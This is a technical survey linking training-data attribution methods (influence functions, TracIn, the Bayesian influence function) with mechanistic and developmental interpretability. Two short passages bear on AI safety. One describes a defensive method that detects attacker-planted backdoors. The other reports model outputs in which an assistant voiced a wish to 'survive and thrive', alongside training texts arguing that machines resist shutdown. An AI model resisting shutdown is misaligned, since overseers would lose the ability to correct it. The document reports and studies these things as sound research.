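# Connecting training-data attribution with mechanistic and developmental interpretability

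## What is being joined, and the ideas needed to follow it

Training-data attribution, mechanistic interpretability and developmental interpretability are three ways to explain why a trained neural network behaves as it does. Attribution means estimating which training examples are responsible for a behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability means trying to reverse-engineer the network's internal computations and find the parts that produce the behaviour. Developmental interpretability means studying how and when those parts form during training.

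A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For each batch of text, the training algorithm computes a loss, which is high when the model assigned low probability to the tokens that came next. It then computes the gradient, the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. After many such steps, the weights carry out recognisable computations, which produce the model's behaviour. Training data therefore affects behaviour by changing the weights, and through them the model's internal mechanisms.

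Attribution usually connects the two ends of this chain by listing the training examples that influenced a given output, without explaining what those examples produced inside the model. Mechanistic work covers the link from mechanism to behaviour, normally in a finished model. Developmental work covers the link from weight updates to mechanism by comparing checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), but it often does not identify which data drove the change. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) describes most mechanistic research as static because researchers can work out what a component computes but lack tools for finding what in the training corpus caused it. A joint explanation would identify the data, the mechanism it produced and the behaviour that mechanism causes.

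### Influence functions

The obvious way to learn how one training example affected a model is to delete the example, train again and compare the two models. This is called leave-one-out retraining, and it requires a full training run for each example. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) brought influence functions, a shortcut that statisticians had developed in the 1970s and 80s, to deep learning.

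Write $J(\theta)$ for the average loss over $N$ training examples at weights $\theta$, and suppose that training has reached the minimum $\theta^*$, where the gradient of $J$ is zero. Give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the objective becomes $J(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$, where $L$ is the loss on that example. The minimum shifts by a small amount $\Delta$. The gradient must be zero at the new minimum too, which to first order means $H\Delta+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\theta^*)\approx 0$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving gives $\Delta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$. Any quantity $f$ that varies smoothly with the weights changes by its own gradient times $\Delta$, so the influence of $z$ on $f$, per unit of $\epsilon$, is

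$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=-\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

Adding a second copy of $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon=1/N$, and removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/N$. If $f$ is the loss on a test example, a negative influence means that $z$ helps the model on that example.

The gradient of the example's loss gives the direction and strength of that example's push on the weights. It tends to be large for examples the model gets badly wrong, which is why outliers and mislabelled items rank high. The gradient of $f$ picks out the part of this movement that affects the chosen quantity. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the data by making the shift small in directions of high curvature, where moving the weights would hurt many other examples, and large in directions the other examples barely constrain. Koh and Liang showed that this factor matters using a classifier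 for handwritten 1s and 7s. Leaving out the inverse Hessian made every training image with the test image's label appear helpful, including many that were harmful when it was included.

Another of their cases bears on whether data and mechanism are better studied together. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 young children from the training set, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. The learned coefficients did not expose the fault, since 14 of the 127 input variables had larger coefficients than the one marking a child. The fault was visible in the influence scores, where each of the four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

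Unlike logistic regression, neural networks don't have a single well-behaved minimum, and nobody trains them all the way to a minimum. Their Hessians have directions of almost no curvature, where the inverse becomes very large, and sometimes of negative curvature, where the formula makes no sense. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H+\lambda I$, adding a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. With $\lambda=0.01$, the inverse multiplies the contribution of a direction with curvature 0.0001 by about 99 instead of 10,000. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, point out that damping is equivalent to penalising distance from the trained weights. Their own method replaces the inverse Hessian with a covariance over nearby models.

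Damping also changes what the formula estimates. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) interpret the damped score as a more local estimate of where the weights would go if one trained on the extra example while penalising any drift from the present weights and outputs. They therefore expect influence functions to miss strongly nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits. If so, influence functions may be poorly suited to explaining where circuits come from.

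The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation required. The Hessian of a model with 52 billion weights has 52 billion rows and as many columns. Koh and Liang's iterative method avoids writing the matrix down, but it can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues handled a model of this size with EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature.

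1. Replace the Hessian by the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a relative that treats the network's outputs as linear in its weights near the present point and never has negative curvature.
2. Treat the layers as unrelated, so that each has its own block of curvature.
3. Within a layer, the gradient is a product of the layer's inputs and the gradient arriving at its outputs. Assume that these vary independently. The block then factors into one matrix for the inputs and one for the outputs, and inverting the two small matrices inverts the block. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs this takes on the order of $10^9$ operations, against $10^{18}$ for the full block.
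4. Keep the directions that this factorisation yields, but measure the curvature along each of them afresh from data. This is the eigenvalue correction, and damping now just means adding $\lambda$ to each measured value.

One then multiplies $\nabla f$ by the approximate inverse once and takes a dot product with each training example's gradient. Kreer and colleagues note that using more data to fit the factorisation does not reduce its error. Grosse and colleagues also computed influence only through the multilayer-perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position in a text separately. They left out the attention layers, which carry information between positions and contain the best-understood language-model circuit.

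### Retraining as the standard, and the LDS

An influence score is a prediction about a training run that has not been done, so testing it requires doing the run. Koh and Liang did this for a convolutional network that had not converged and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss. The network had only 2,616 parameters, though, and they started each retraining from the already trained weights, which is an easier test than retraining from scratch.

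Retraining without one example is a poor test of attribution methods for larger networks, even when it is feasible, because a single example has a tiny effect and the random data order and starting weights add noise. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) instead. To compute it, one trains a model on each of many random, equal-sized subsets of the training data. For each subset, the attribution method predicts the model's output on a test example by adding up the scores of the training examples in that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the real outputs, averaged over test examples. Park and colleagues needed 100 to 500 trained models to estimate it, far fewer than one per training example. On this measure, influence-function estimators did markedly worse on standard vision and language networks than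 their record on simple models would suggest.

Because the LDS compares rankings, a method can do well on it and still get the size of every effect wrong. It also tests sums over large random subsets, whereas people who use attribution mostly look at the top of the list. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a test that removes the training examples ranked highest for a correctly classified test example, retrains the model, and checks whether the prediction flips. There is some theoretical reason to trust the top of a list more than the exact scores. *TRAK* is also the name of Park and colleagues' attribution method, which approximates the network by a linear model and compresses the gradients by random projection. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), the linear approximation distorts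 scores substantially but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones, while using too few projections can lose that separation. The proof covers only models with fewer parameters than training examples.

### Adding up effects along training

The classical formula uses only the final weights, so it cannot distinguish an example seen early from one seen late. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, took another route with a method they named TracIn. Each time training uses an example $z$, the loss on a test example $z'$ changes by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn is the sum of these changes over all the steps that used $z$:

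$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\eta_t\,\nabla L(z',\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

A positive total means training on $z$ lowered the loss on $z'$. In practice, researchers evaluate the gradients at a few checkpoints, which may reduce accuracy, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

TracIn approximately tracks how each training example changed the loss during training, rather than estimating what would happen if the example were deleted. If the training set contains two copies of a sentence, deleting one may change nothing, but TracIn still assigns credit to both. This can be an advantage for developmental questions. Garima and colleagues applied TracIn to an image classifier and found different mislabelled images at different checkpoints, with more deer and frogs early in training and more trucks later, probably because the network learned the classes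 at different times.

TracIn ignores what happens after each step, although later training can amplify or erase an early change. Unrolling accounts for this by differentiating through the whole sequence of updates. Each later step multiplies the early change by $I-\eta H$, so changes in high-curvature directions fade and those in flat directions persist. The exact calculation requires the weights from every step, and the largest model Bae and colleagues knew of it being applied to had 300,000 parameters. Their approximation, SOURCE, divides training into segments, treats the gradients and curvature as steady within each, and needed six checkpoints in their experiments. With a single segment, it reduces to roughly the damped influence function with $\lambda = 1/(\eta T)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $T$ is the number of steps. Damping can then be interpreted as accounting for training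 that was too short for the weights to move far along the flat directions.

### Heads, circuits and features

Current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers, called activations, for each position in a text, and its attention heads move information from one position to another. At each position, a head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens up to that point, then adds a mix of information from those tokens to the position's vector, weighted by the attention each token received.

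The standard example is the induction head. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and, some lines later, "Mrs" again. A previous-token head in an early layer has already copied the identity of each token into the position after it, so the position of "Dalloway" records that "Mrs" came before it. At the second "Mrs", an induction head in a later layer matches the current token to that record, attends to "Dalloway" and raises its probability as the next token. The same rule completes "A B ... A" with B for any tokens A and B.

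*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, which rules out any help from memorised phrases. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and makes the model more likely to output that token (copying). The prefix-matching score is roughly the share of a head's attention that goes to the token an induction rule would select, averaged over the repeated sequence.

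The same paper did much to start the developmental study of language models. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that, in every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared early and within a short window. In-context learning, which they measured as the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, improved sharply in the same window. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. They rated their evidence as causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a causal test on models somewhat larger than the small ones. Silencing all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on a synthetic sequence task, while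 silencing the same number of other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so something else in it also contributes.

Theory can sometimes predict when such a structure will form. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that training a modified transformer on a minimal task stays within 19 dimensions of weight space. In their experiments, only three of these dimensions accounted for the induction head, and the time until it emerged grew with the square of the context length.

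A previous-token head and an induction head together form a circuit, a set of components that jointly carry out an identifiable computation. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) defines a circuit more finely, as features and the weights that connect them. A feature is a direction in the activations that stands for some recognisable property, such as the text being in French. Features are often hard to identify from single neurons, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. A penalty keeps most entries at zero for any one token. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to one property, but the training objective doesn't guarantee this.

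### Where attribution and mechanism meet

The $f$ in the derivation of the influence function can be something other than a loss, such as the prefix-matching score of one head or the activation of one SAE feature. The formula then ranks training examples by their estimated effect on that component. Chen and colleagues base their method on this substitution, and also restrict the gradients and the curvature to the component's own weights. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a post that accompanied the paper by Grosse and colleagues, had already described influence functions as a top-down approach, starting from behaviour, and the study of individual units and small circuits as a bottom-up one. It predicted that the two "should meet in the middle".

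The evidence connecting training data to mechanisms varies in strength. Theoretical results hold only under their assumptions, most of which real networks violate. Influence scores computed from a finished model link examples to a component, but they remain estimates until someone tests them by retraining. Computing the scores at successive checkpoints adds timing, which can rule out data that arrived after a component had formed but can't show that the earlier data caused it. Controlled training on data designed by the experimenter does establish cause, but usually in models and corpora much simpler than those in use. Retraining on natural text with selected examples removed or repeated tests the claim most directly, provided there is a control that uses the same number of random examples. It also takes a lot of compute, and Chen and colleagues retrained only models of 160 million parameters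 or fewer. Fine-tuning studies need less compute and can use larger models, but they mostly show how new data alter existing mechanisms, which is weaker evidence about where those mechanisms came from.

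## Theory of influence as a covariance over nearby models

Even very small neural networks lack the single, smoothly moving minimum that the classical influence function assumes. Suppose a network with two weights multiplies its input by $\theta_1\theta_2$, the correct multiplier is 1, and the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta_1\theta_2-1)^2$. Every pair of weights whose product is 1 fits perfectly, and these pairs form a curve, so there is no single minimum to follow. At the point (1, 1), the Hessian has eigenvalue 2 across the curve and 0 along it. Because of the zero eigenvalue, the Hessian has no inverse and the influence formula is undefined.

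Damping is one way to handle this. Kreer and colleagues instead define influence using the Bayesian influence function (BIF), which averages over many nearby models and doesn't require inverting a matrix. The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models with degenerate minima like the curve above.

### Complexity as volume

A statistical model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the predictions change as the weights move, is positive definite. All other models are singular, including neural networks. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure how degenerate a particular minimum $\theta^*$ is by the volume of good solutions around it. Let $V(\delta)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\delta$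 of the minimum. As $\delta$ shrinks,

$$V(\delta)\approx c\,\delta^{\,\mathrm{LLC}}\,(-\log\delta)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number that matters much less than the exponent. The exponent is the local learning coefficient (LLC). For the loss $\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2$ the LLC is 1, and halving the tolerance halves the area. For $\theta_1^2\theta_2^4$ it is 1/4, and halving the tolerance removes only about 16% of the area. For the two-weight network at (1, 1) it is 1/2, because only movement across the curve raises the loss. A regular model with $d$ weights always has an LLC of $d/2$, so in that case the LLC only counts weights.

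A low LLC means that many nearby settings of the weights perform almost equally well, so the solution is simple in this sense. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower LLCs and better test accuracy, even though most of the training losses had fallen to nearly zero. Wang and Murfet (2026) point out in *Patterning* that changing the data distribution also changes the LLC of each minimum, which is one way the data can affect which solution a model learns.

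### The local posterior and the free energy

Bayesian learning produces a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior, instead of a single setting. The posterior of a large network spans far too many minima for anyone to explore. Lau and colleagues therefore confine it to the neighbourhood of one trained model:

$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\Big(-N\beta J(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

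Here $J$ is the average loss over $N$ training examples, as before. The first term favours weights with low training loss, and the inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly. The second penalises distance from $\theta^*$, with localisation strength $\gamma$. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), $\gamma$ should be small enough for this distribution, called the local posterior, to cover the volume of the minimum, but large enough to exclude neighbouring minima.

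The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its total posterior weight before normalisation, so regions with lower free energy are more probable. A rough argument gives its size when $\beta=1$. The factor $e^{-NJ}$ is only appreciable where the loss is within about $1/N$ of its minimum, and by the volume law those weights occupy a volume of about $N^{-\mathrm{LLC}}$. The total weight is then about $e^{-NJ(\theta^*)}N^{-\mathrm{LLC}}$, and the free energy is

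$$F\approx N J(\theta^*)+\mathrm{LLC}\cdot\log N.$$

Watanabe proved this expansion under technical conditions, with remaining terms that grow no faster than $\log\log N$.

When two solutions have equal loss, the first terms cancel and the posterior favours the solution with the lower LLC, because far more weight settings implement it. For example, if $N=10{,}000$ and the LLCs are 10 and 12, the free energies differ by $2\times 9.2=18.4$, and the posterior favours the simpler solution by about 100 million to one. The two would be equally favoured if the more complex solution's loss were just 0.0018 lower per example. Since the loss term grows in proportion to $N$ and the complexity term only with $\log N$, more data shifts the posterior towards solutions that are more accurate and more complex.

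Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC as $N\beta$ times the difference between the average loss over the local posterior and the loss at $\theta^*$, with $\beta=1/\log N$. In other words, they perturb the weights around $\theta^*$ and measure how much the loss rises on average.

### Influence as a covariance

The BIF uses the same local posterior. Set $\beta=1$ and give one example $z$ extra weight $\epsilon$, which multiplies the probability of each $\theta$ by $e^{-\epsilon L(z,\theta)}$. The average of a quantity $f$ over the reweighted distribution is

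$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[f]=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta)\,e^{-\epsilon L(z,\theta)}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\epsilon L(z,\theta)}\big]},$$

where the averages on the right are over the original distribution. Differentiate at $\epsilon=0$. The numerator contributes $-\mathbb{E}[fL]$ and the denominator contributes $+\mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[L]$, so

$$\mathrm{BIF}(z,f)=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\theta),L(z,\theta)\big).$$

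The extra weight applies to the summed loss, so $\epsilon=1$ adds a full copy of $z$ and $\epsilon=-1$ removes $z$. If $f$ is the loss on a test example and it rises and falls with the loss on $z$ across nearby models, the BIF is negative, so more weight on $z$ would lower the test loss. As with the classical formula, $f$ can also be a measurement of an internal component. Susceptibilities, which measure how a component responds to a shift in the training distribution, are covariances of this kind.

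A one-weight example shows how this relates to the damped classical formula. Let $u$ be the weight's displacement from its trained value. Suppose $f$ has gradient 2, the example's loss has gradient 3, the summed training loss has curvature 10, and $\gamma=2$. The local posterior is proportional to $\exp(-5u^2-u^2)$, a bell curve with variance $1/12$. The covariance of $2u$ and $3u$ is $6/12$, so the BIF is −0.5. The damped classical formula also gives $-2\times3/(10+2)=-0.5$.

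If the curvature is instead zero, the undamped formula divides by zero, but the local posterior still has variance $1/\gamma=1/2$, and the BIF is −3. The BIF is finite only because of the localisation, and halving $\gamma$ would double it. The BIF therefore doesn't remove the arbitrariness of damping in flat directions.

Unlike the damped formula, the BIF also depends on the curvatures of $f$ and the example's loss. If these are 4 and 6 in the earlier example with curvature 10, the covariance gains $\tfrac12\times4\times6/12^2\approx0.083$, and the BIF becomes −0.583. This term remains even if both gradients are zero, when the classical score would be zero. Two examples that a model has fitted perfectly can therefore still influence each other if they depend on the same weights. Kreer and colleagues show that the damped formula is the leading term in general, provided that the local posterior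 is close to a Gaussian, and that it dominates as the training set grows. They also state that the Gaussian approximation is invalid for neural networks, so the agreement is a check on the definition but can't be used to estimate how much the BIF and the damped formula differ in practice.

The covariance exists whether or not $\theta^*$ is a minimum, so researchers can compute the BIF at any checkpoint, including at the boundaries between developmental stages.

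### Estimating it

Nobody can write down the local posterior of a real network, so Kreer and colleagues sample from it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise.

1. Start at the checkpoint $\theta^*$. At each step, compute the gradient of the average loss on a random batch, $g_t$, and update the weights by
$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{2}\big(N\beta\,g_t+\gamma(\theta_t-\theta^*)\big)+\text{noise},$$
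where the noise is Gaussian with variance equal to the step size $\eta$. The gradient pulls the weights towards low loss, the second term pulls them back to the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them moving.
2. At each step, run all the training examples and test examples of interest through the perturbed model and record their losses. Each example accumulates a list of losses, called its loss trace. It is common to discard the first steps, before the chain has settled.
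3. Repeat from the checkpoint with fresh noise to get several independent chains.
4. Compute the sample covariance between each training trace and each test trace, and reverse the sign.

The BIF requires gradients only for the random batches. The scored examples require only forward passes, and every pair of examples can use the same set of perturbed models. Scoring individual tokens takes little extra compute, because the loss on a text is the sum of its token losses, which the forward pass already computes. EK-FAC would need a separate scoring pass for each token. The BIF also works with any differentiable layer. In their language experiments, Kreer and colleagues perturbed the attention weights, which EK-FAC leaves out, and in the comparison of compute requirements they perturbed the MLP weights too.

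An example whose loss swings widely under any perturbation will have large covariances with many others. Kreer and colleagues therefore also divide the covariance by the standard deviations of the two traces, which turns it into a correlation between −1 and 1. On Pythia-2.8B, a public language model with 2.8 billion weights, the strongest token correlations linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three". Normalising discards the size of the loss changes, so two losses that barely move can be perfectly correlated, and the correlation no longer estimates how much removing one example would change the loss on another.

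The calculation doesn't require the model to have trained on $z$. A high score shows that two examples depend on the same weights in the same way, and it is a claim about training only if $z$ was in the training set. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses this to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and later activates with a trigger. The method correlates the loss on a new input with the losses on a small set of trusted examples, and flags the input if the correlations are weak. On a standard set of image backdoors, covering seven attacks and four datasets, the method averaged 0.93 on a measure of defence effectiveness, against 0.83 for the next best. This result, from a group that did not develop the BIF, is decent evidence that the covariance picks up shared mechanisms, but it doesn't test predictions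 about retraining.

### Tests against retraining

Kreer and colleagues ran their main test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small labelled photographs, with ResNet-9, a convolutional network of about 2 million weights. They trained 100 networks from scratch on random subsets of the data, computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), and repeated the procedure with five random seeds. The BIF and EK-FAC scored about the same. The BIF was slightly ahead when there were few training examples to score and slightly behind, within the margin of error, when there were many. Both beat TRAK and GradSim, a plain dot product of gradients, although TRAK normally averages over several models and here had only one. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF.

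This result warrants some caution. The LDS varied substantially from seed to seed, while the BIF and EK-FAC agreed with each other within each seed. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general miss part of the real effect of training examples. They also computed the scores on a network trained for eight passes through the data, but compared them with networks trained for one. Their formula for the LDS correlates predictions with outcomes across test images within each retrained network, whereas Park and colleagues correlated across retrained networks for each test image. If the code follows the formula, a method could score well by predicting which images are hard for any network.

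The BIF did worse on language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts. EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.221, GradSim 0.198 and the BIF 0.110, with standard deviations between 0.109 and 0.125. GradSim scored higher than the BIF even though it ignores curvature and the BIF's figure was the best from a wide search over sampling settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to immature sampling practice and expect to close it.

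The BIF's advantage is its speed on large models. On the largest Pythia models in the comparison, up to 2.8 billion weights, it was about two orders of magnitude faster than EK-FAC with the same peak GPU memory. That comparison used only 400 training sequences and 18 test queries, which favors the BIF. EK-FAC spends most of its time fitting curvature matrices that it can reuse for any number of queries, while the BIF has to run every new example through all of the perturbed models. Kreer and colleagues did no retraining at this scale because it would have taken too much compute, so the accuracy of these faster scores is untested. In their slides for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, they list the choice of sampling settings and the question of what the method can reveal about a model's internal structure among the method's limitations.

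### Does the sampler reach the local posterior?

The covariance identity is exact for the local posterior, but SGLD may not sample from that distribution. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, show that the usual convergence guarantees fail for degenerate losses because they require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance. The loss of a linear network with $k$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2k$, so even with two layers the gradient grows cubically. Older results show that the basic algorithm can diverge in such cases.

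Linear networks are also useful for testing LLC estimates because their exact LLCs are known. Hitchcock and Hoogland ran five samplers on linear networks of up to about 100 million weights and compared the estimated LLCs with the true values. Every sampler was accurate at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at that step size. RMSProp-SGLD, which rescales the step for each weight, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and better at ranking solutions by complexity. On an attention head in a small transformer, where the true LLC is unknown, RMSProp-SGLD failed visibly when the step size was too large, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates.

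Kreer and colleagues also found that rescaled variants worked better. But the benchmark only tests the average loss over the samples, and a sampler could get that right while getting the covariance between two particular examples wrong. The chains may also be too short. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that LLC estimators based on SGLD need many passes through the data to settle. In the CIFAR-10 test, each chain made only about two passes, though the LDS was stable across a range of settings as long as the loss traces converged.

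The definition of the BIF includes $\beta$ and $\gamma$, so even with a better sampler, someone would still have to choose which distribution to sample from. Kreer and colleagues used $N\beta=2{,}000$ and $\gamma=7{,}000$ for the token correlations in Pythia-2.8B, but $N\beta=30$ and $\gamma=300$ for the comparison of computing requirements. In the Pythia-14M test, with $N\beta=800$ and $\gamma=50{,}000$, the data outweighs the localisation only in directions where the average loss has curvature above 62.5. In much flatter directions, the BIF is, to first order, a dot product of gradients plus sampling noise. This may partly explain why GradSim did better.

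### Does gradient descent behave like Bayesian learning?

Even with perfect sampling, the BIF measures how a Bayesian posterior would respond to a change in the data, but real models are trained by gradient descent. Kreer and colleagues expect the BIF to predict the results of retraining only if retraining approximates Bayesian inference. Wang and Murfet make the same assumption when they argue that training favours low-LLC solutions, and they call it a hypothesis with some theoretical and empirical support. Using a local posterior also assumes that a retrained model would behave like the models near the current checkpoint, though it might end up far from them.

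Training is random, so one dataset gives a distribution of trained models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines attribution as predicting how this distribution changes when an example is removed. The BIF is a version of this that uses a local posterior as the distribution and predicts the change in its mean.

Their results also give the classical formula a better foundation than the two-weight example suggests. They prove that, under their conditions, unrolling converges to the classical influence function plus a component in the flat directions. The inverse Hessian becomes a pseudoinverse, which inverts only the non-zero eigenvalues. In a small regression task, the correlation between the predictions of unrolling and the classical formula reached about 90% late in training. The proof works without a single minimum or a Bayesian posterior.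 It requires that the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions at the minima, and that the non-zero eigenvalues don't come arbitrarily close to zero. The second condition is doubtful for large networks, which have many directions of very small curvature.

The distributional view also makes leave-one-out retraining usable as a test. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found almost no correlation between predicted and actual effects in individual models, but a clear one when they averaged over many random seeds. Fixing the seed doesn't solve the problem, since removing one example changes when the model sees the others, and training can amplify that difference. They also found that removing 5,000 harmful training images from CIFAR-10 improved test accuracy more when they chose the images by average influence over 10 models trained with different seeds than by influence on a single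 model. Averaging over seeds may also help the BIF, since sampling around one checkpoint captures none of the variation between training runs.

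## Readings of trained models: the layers where influence acts

An influence score is a single number for the whole network, so it doesn't show where in the model a training example has its effect. The simplest way to find this is to split the score by layer. Anthropic suggested doing so in 2023 as a way to get from influence functions to the neurons and circuits behind a behaviour.

### Why the score splits

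Because the EK-FAC approximation gives each layer its own block of curvature, $H_\ell$, with zeros everywhere else, no term mixes two layers. The influence of example $z$ on a quantity $f$ then becomes a sum:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)\approx-\sum_{\ell}\nabla_\ell f^\top\,(H_\ell+\lambda_\ell I)^{-1}\,\nabla_\ell L(z).$$

Here $\nabla_\ell$ is the gradient with respect to the weights of layer $\ell$. Each term multiplies the estimated shift in that layer's weights by the sensitivity of $f$ to those weights. Suppose a network has three layers of one weight each, and $f$ is the log-probability of some output. A positive score then means the training example makes that output more likely.

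| Layer | Gradient of $f$ | Gradient of the example's loss | Curvature plus damping | Weight shift | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −4 | 2 | +2 | +4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The total is 0.5. A second example that contributed 0.5 through layer 3 and nothing elsewhere would tie with this one in a ranking by total, even though this one affects the output strongly through two layers whose effects nearly cancel. Scoring only one layer to save compute can mislead more than using the total. Layer 1 alone makes this example look eight times as helpful as its total does, and layer 3 alone makes it look harmful.

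### Influence over depth in large language models

Grosse and colleagues were the first to compute such profiles for large language models, using four pretrained models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. Each query was a prompt with a completion, and $f$ was the log-probability of the completion. For most experiments they scanned at least 10 million training sequences of 512 tokens. They included only MLP weights in the calculation, partly because these make up most of a transformer's weights and partly because earlier work had located factual knowledge there.

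To get an average profile for the largest model, they took the 500 most influential sequences for each of 50 queries and grouped the layers into nine blocks. Each block contributed about the same amount. Single queries had much less even profiles:

- For famous quotations, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina*, and for simple facts, influence was concentrated in the upper layers.
- For mathematics, programming and translation from English to Mandarin, it was concentrated in the middle layers.
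- For answers in which an assistant played the part of a dangerous AI, it was mostly in the middle, with some at both ends.

The 810-million-weight model had roughly the same patterns, less consistently.

Grosse and colleagues then re-ranked sequences using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. For the query "Inflation is often measured using", completed with "the Consumer Price Index", the top sequences for the lower and upper thirds both discussed the Consumer Price Index by name. The top sequence for the middle third described other economic indicators, such as the trade deficit and consumer confidence, without mentioning the index. In another query, the assistant said it wanted to "survive and thrive". A management text containing that phrase ranked highly for the upper layers, and an essay on why a machine with a goal would resist being switched off ranked highly for the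 middle layers.

Grosse and colleagues also use layers to explain an odd result about word order. A training sequence had a strong influence only if its words came in the same order as the query's. For the English-to-Mandarin query, one sequence of English sentences followed by their translations had an influence of 0.116. Reversing each pair reduced the influence to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. They hypothesise that a model represents text it has already read in its lower layers and uses its upper layers to predict what comes next. A sentence pair with Mandarin first would then teach the lower layers about the Mandarin and the upper layers about the English, which is little use for producing Mandarin. They caution that real training could generalise across word order through nonlinear changes that influence functions miss.

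These profiles are subject to a selection effect. Grosse and colleagues averaged over sequences with high total scores, and also drew the candidates for their rankings by thirds of the layers from the 10,000 sequences with the highest totals. A sequence like the one in the table, with large contributions that cancel, would probably have been excluded. The even average also depends on their choice to set each layer's damping to a tenth of that layer's mean curvature. A single constant for all layers would have shrunk the contributions of low-curvature layers more. They validated the total scores against the local response that damped influence functions approximate, but agreement on the totals doesn't establish that the division among layers is right.

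Cross-language influence grew with model size. English sequences that were influential for an English query had almost no influence on its translations in the smallest model, and progressively more in larger models. This finding concerns total scores, and the layer evidence on cross-language behaviour comes from the translation query, so concluding that the middle layers connect languages would be a stretch.

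### First layer, last layer or middle

Computing influence in only one layer takes less computation, and for years researchers mostly chose the last. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) argued that the first layer was a better choice. Nearly every example uses the last layer's weights, and different examples push them in opposite directions. If one example pushes a weight by +5 and another by −4.9, the weight moves by only 0.1, yet both examples receive large scores through it. Yeh and colleagues measured this with a cancellation ratio, which divides the summed sizes of the individual pushes by how far the weights moved. In this example the ratio is 99.

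To test the idea, they removed the training examples that most supported the correct prediction on a given test example, retrained the model, and recorded the change in its output for the correct class. They then did the same with the examples that most opposed the correct prediction. If the score is good, the output should fall a lot in the first case and rise a lot in the second. The table gives their results for TracIn, which adds up gradient products over checkpoints, on a small convolutional network that classifies news stories by topic.

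| Layers scored | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing supporters | Change after removing opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
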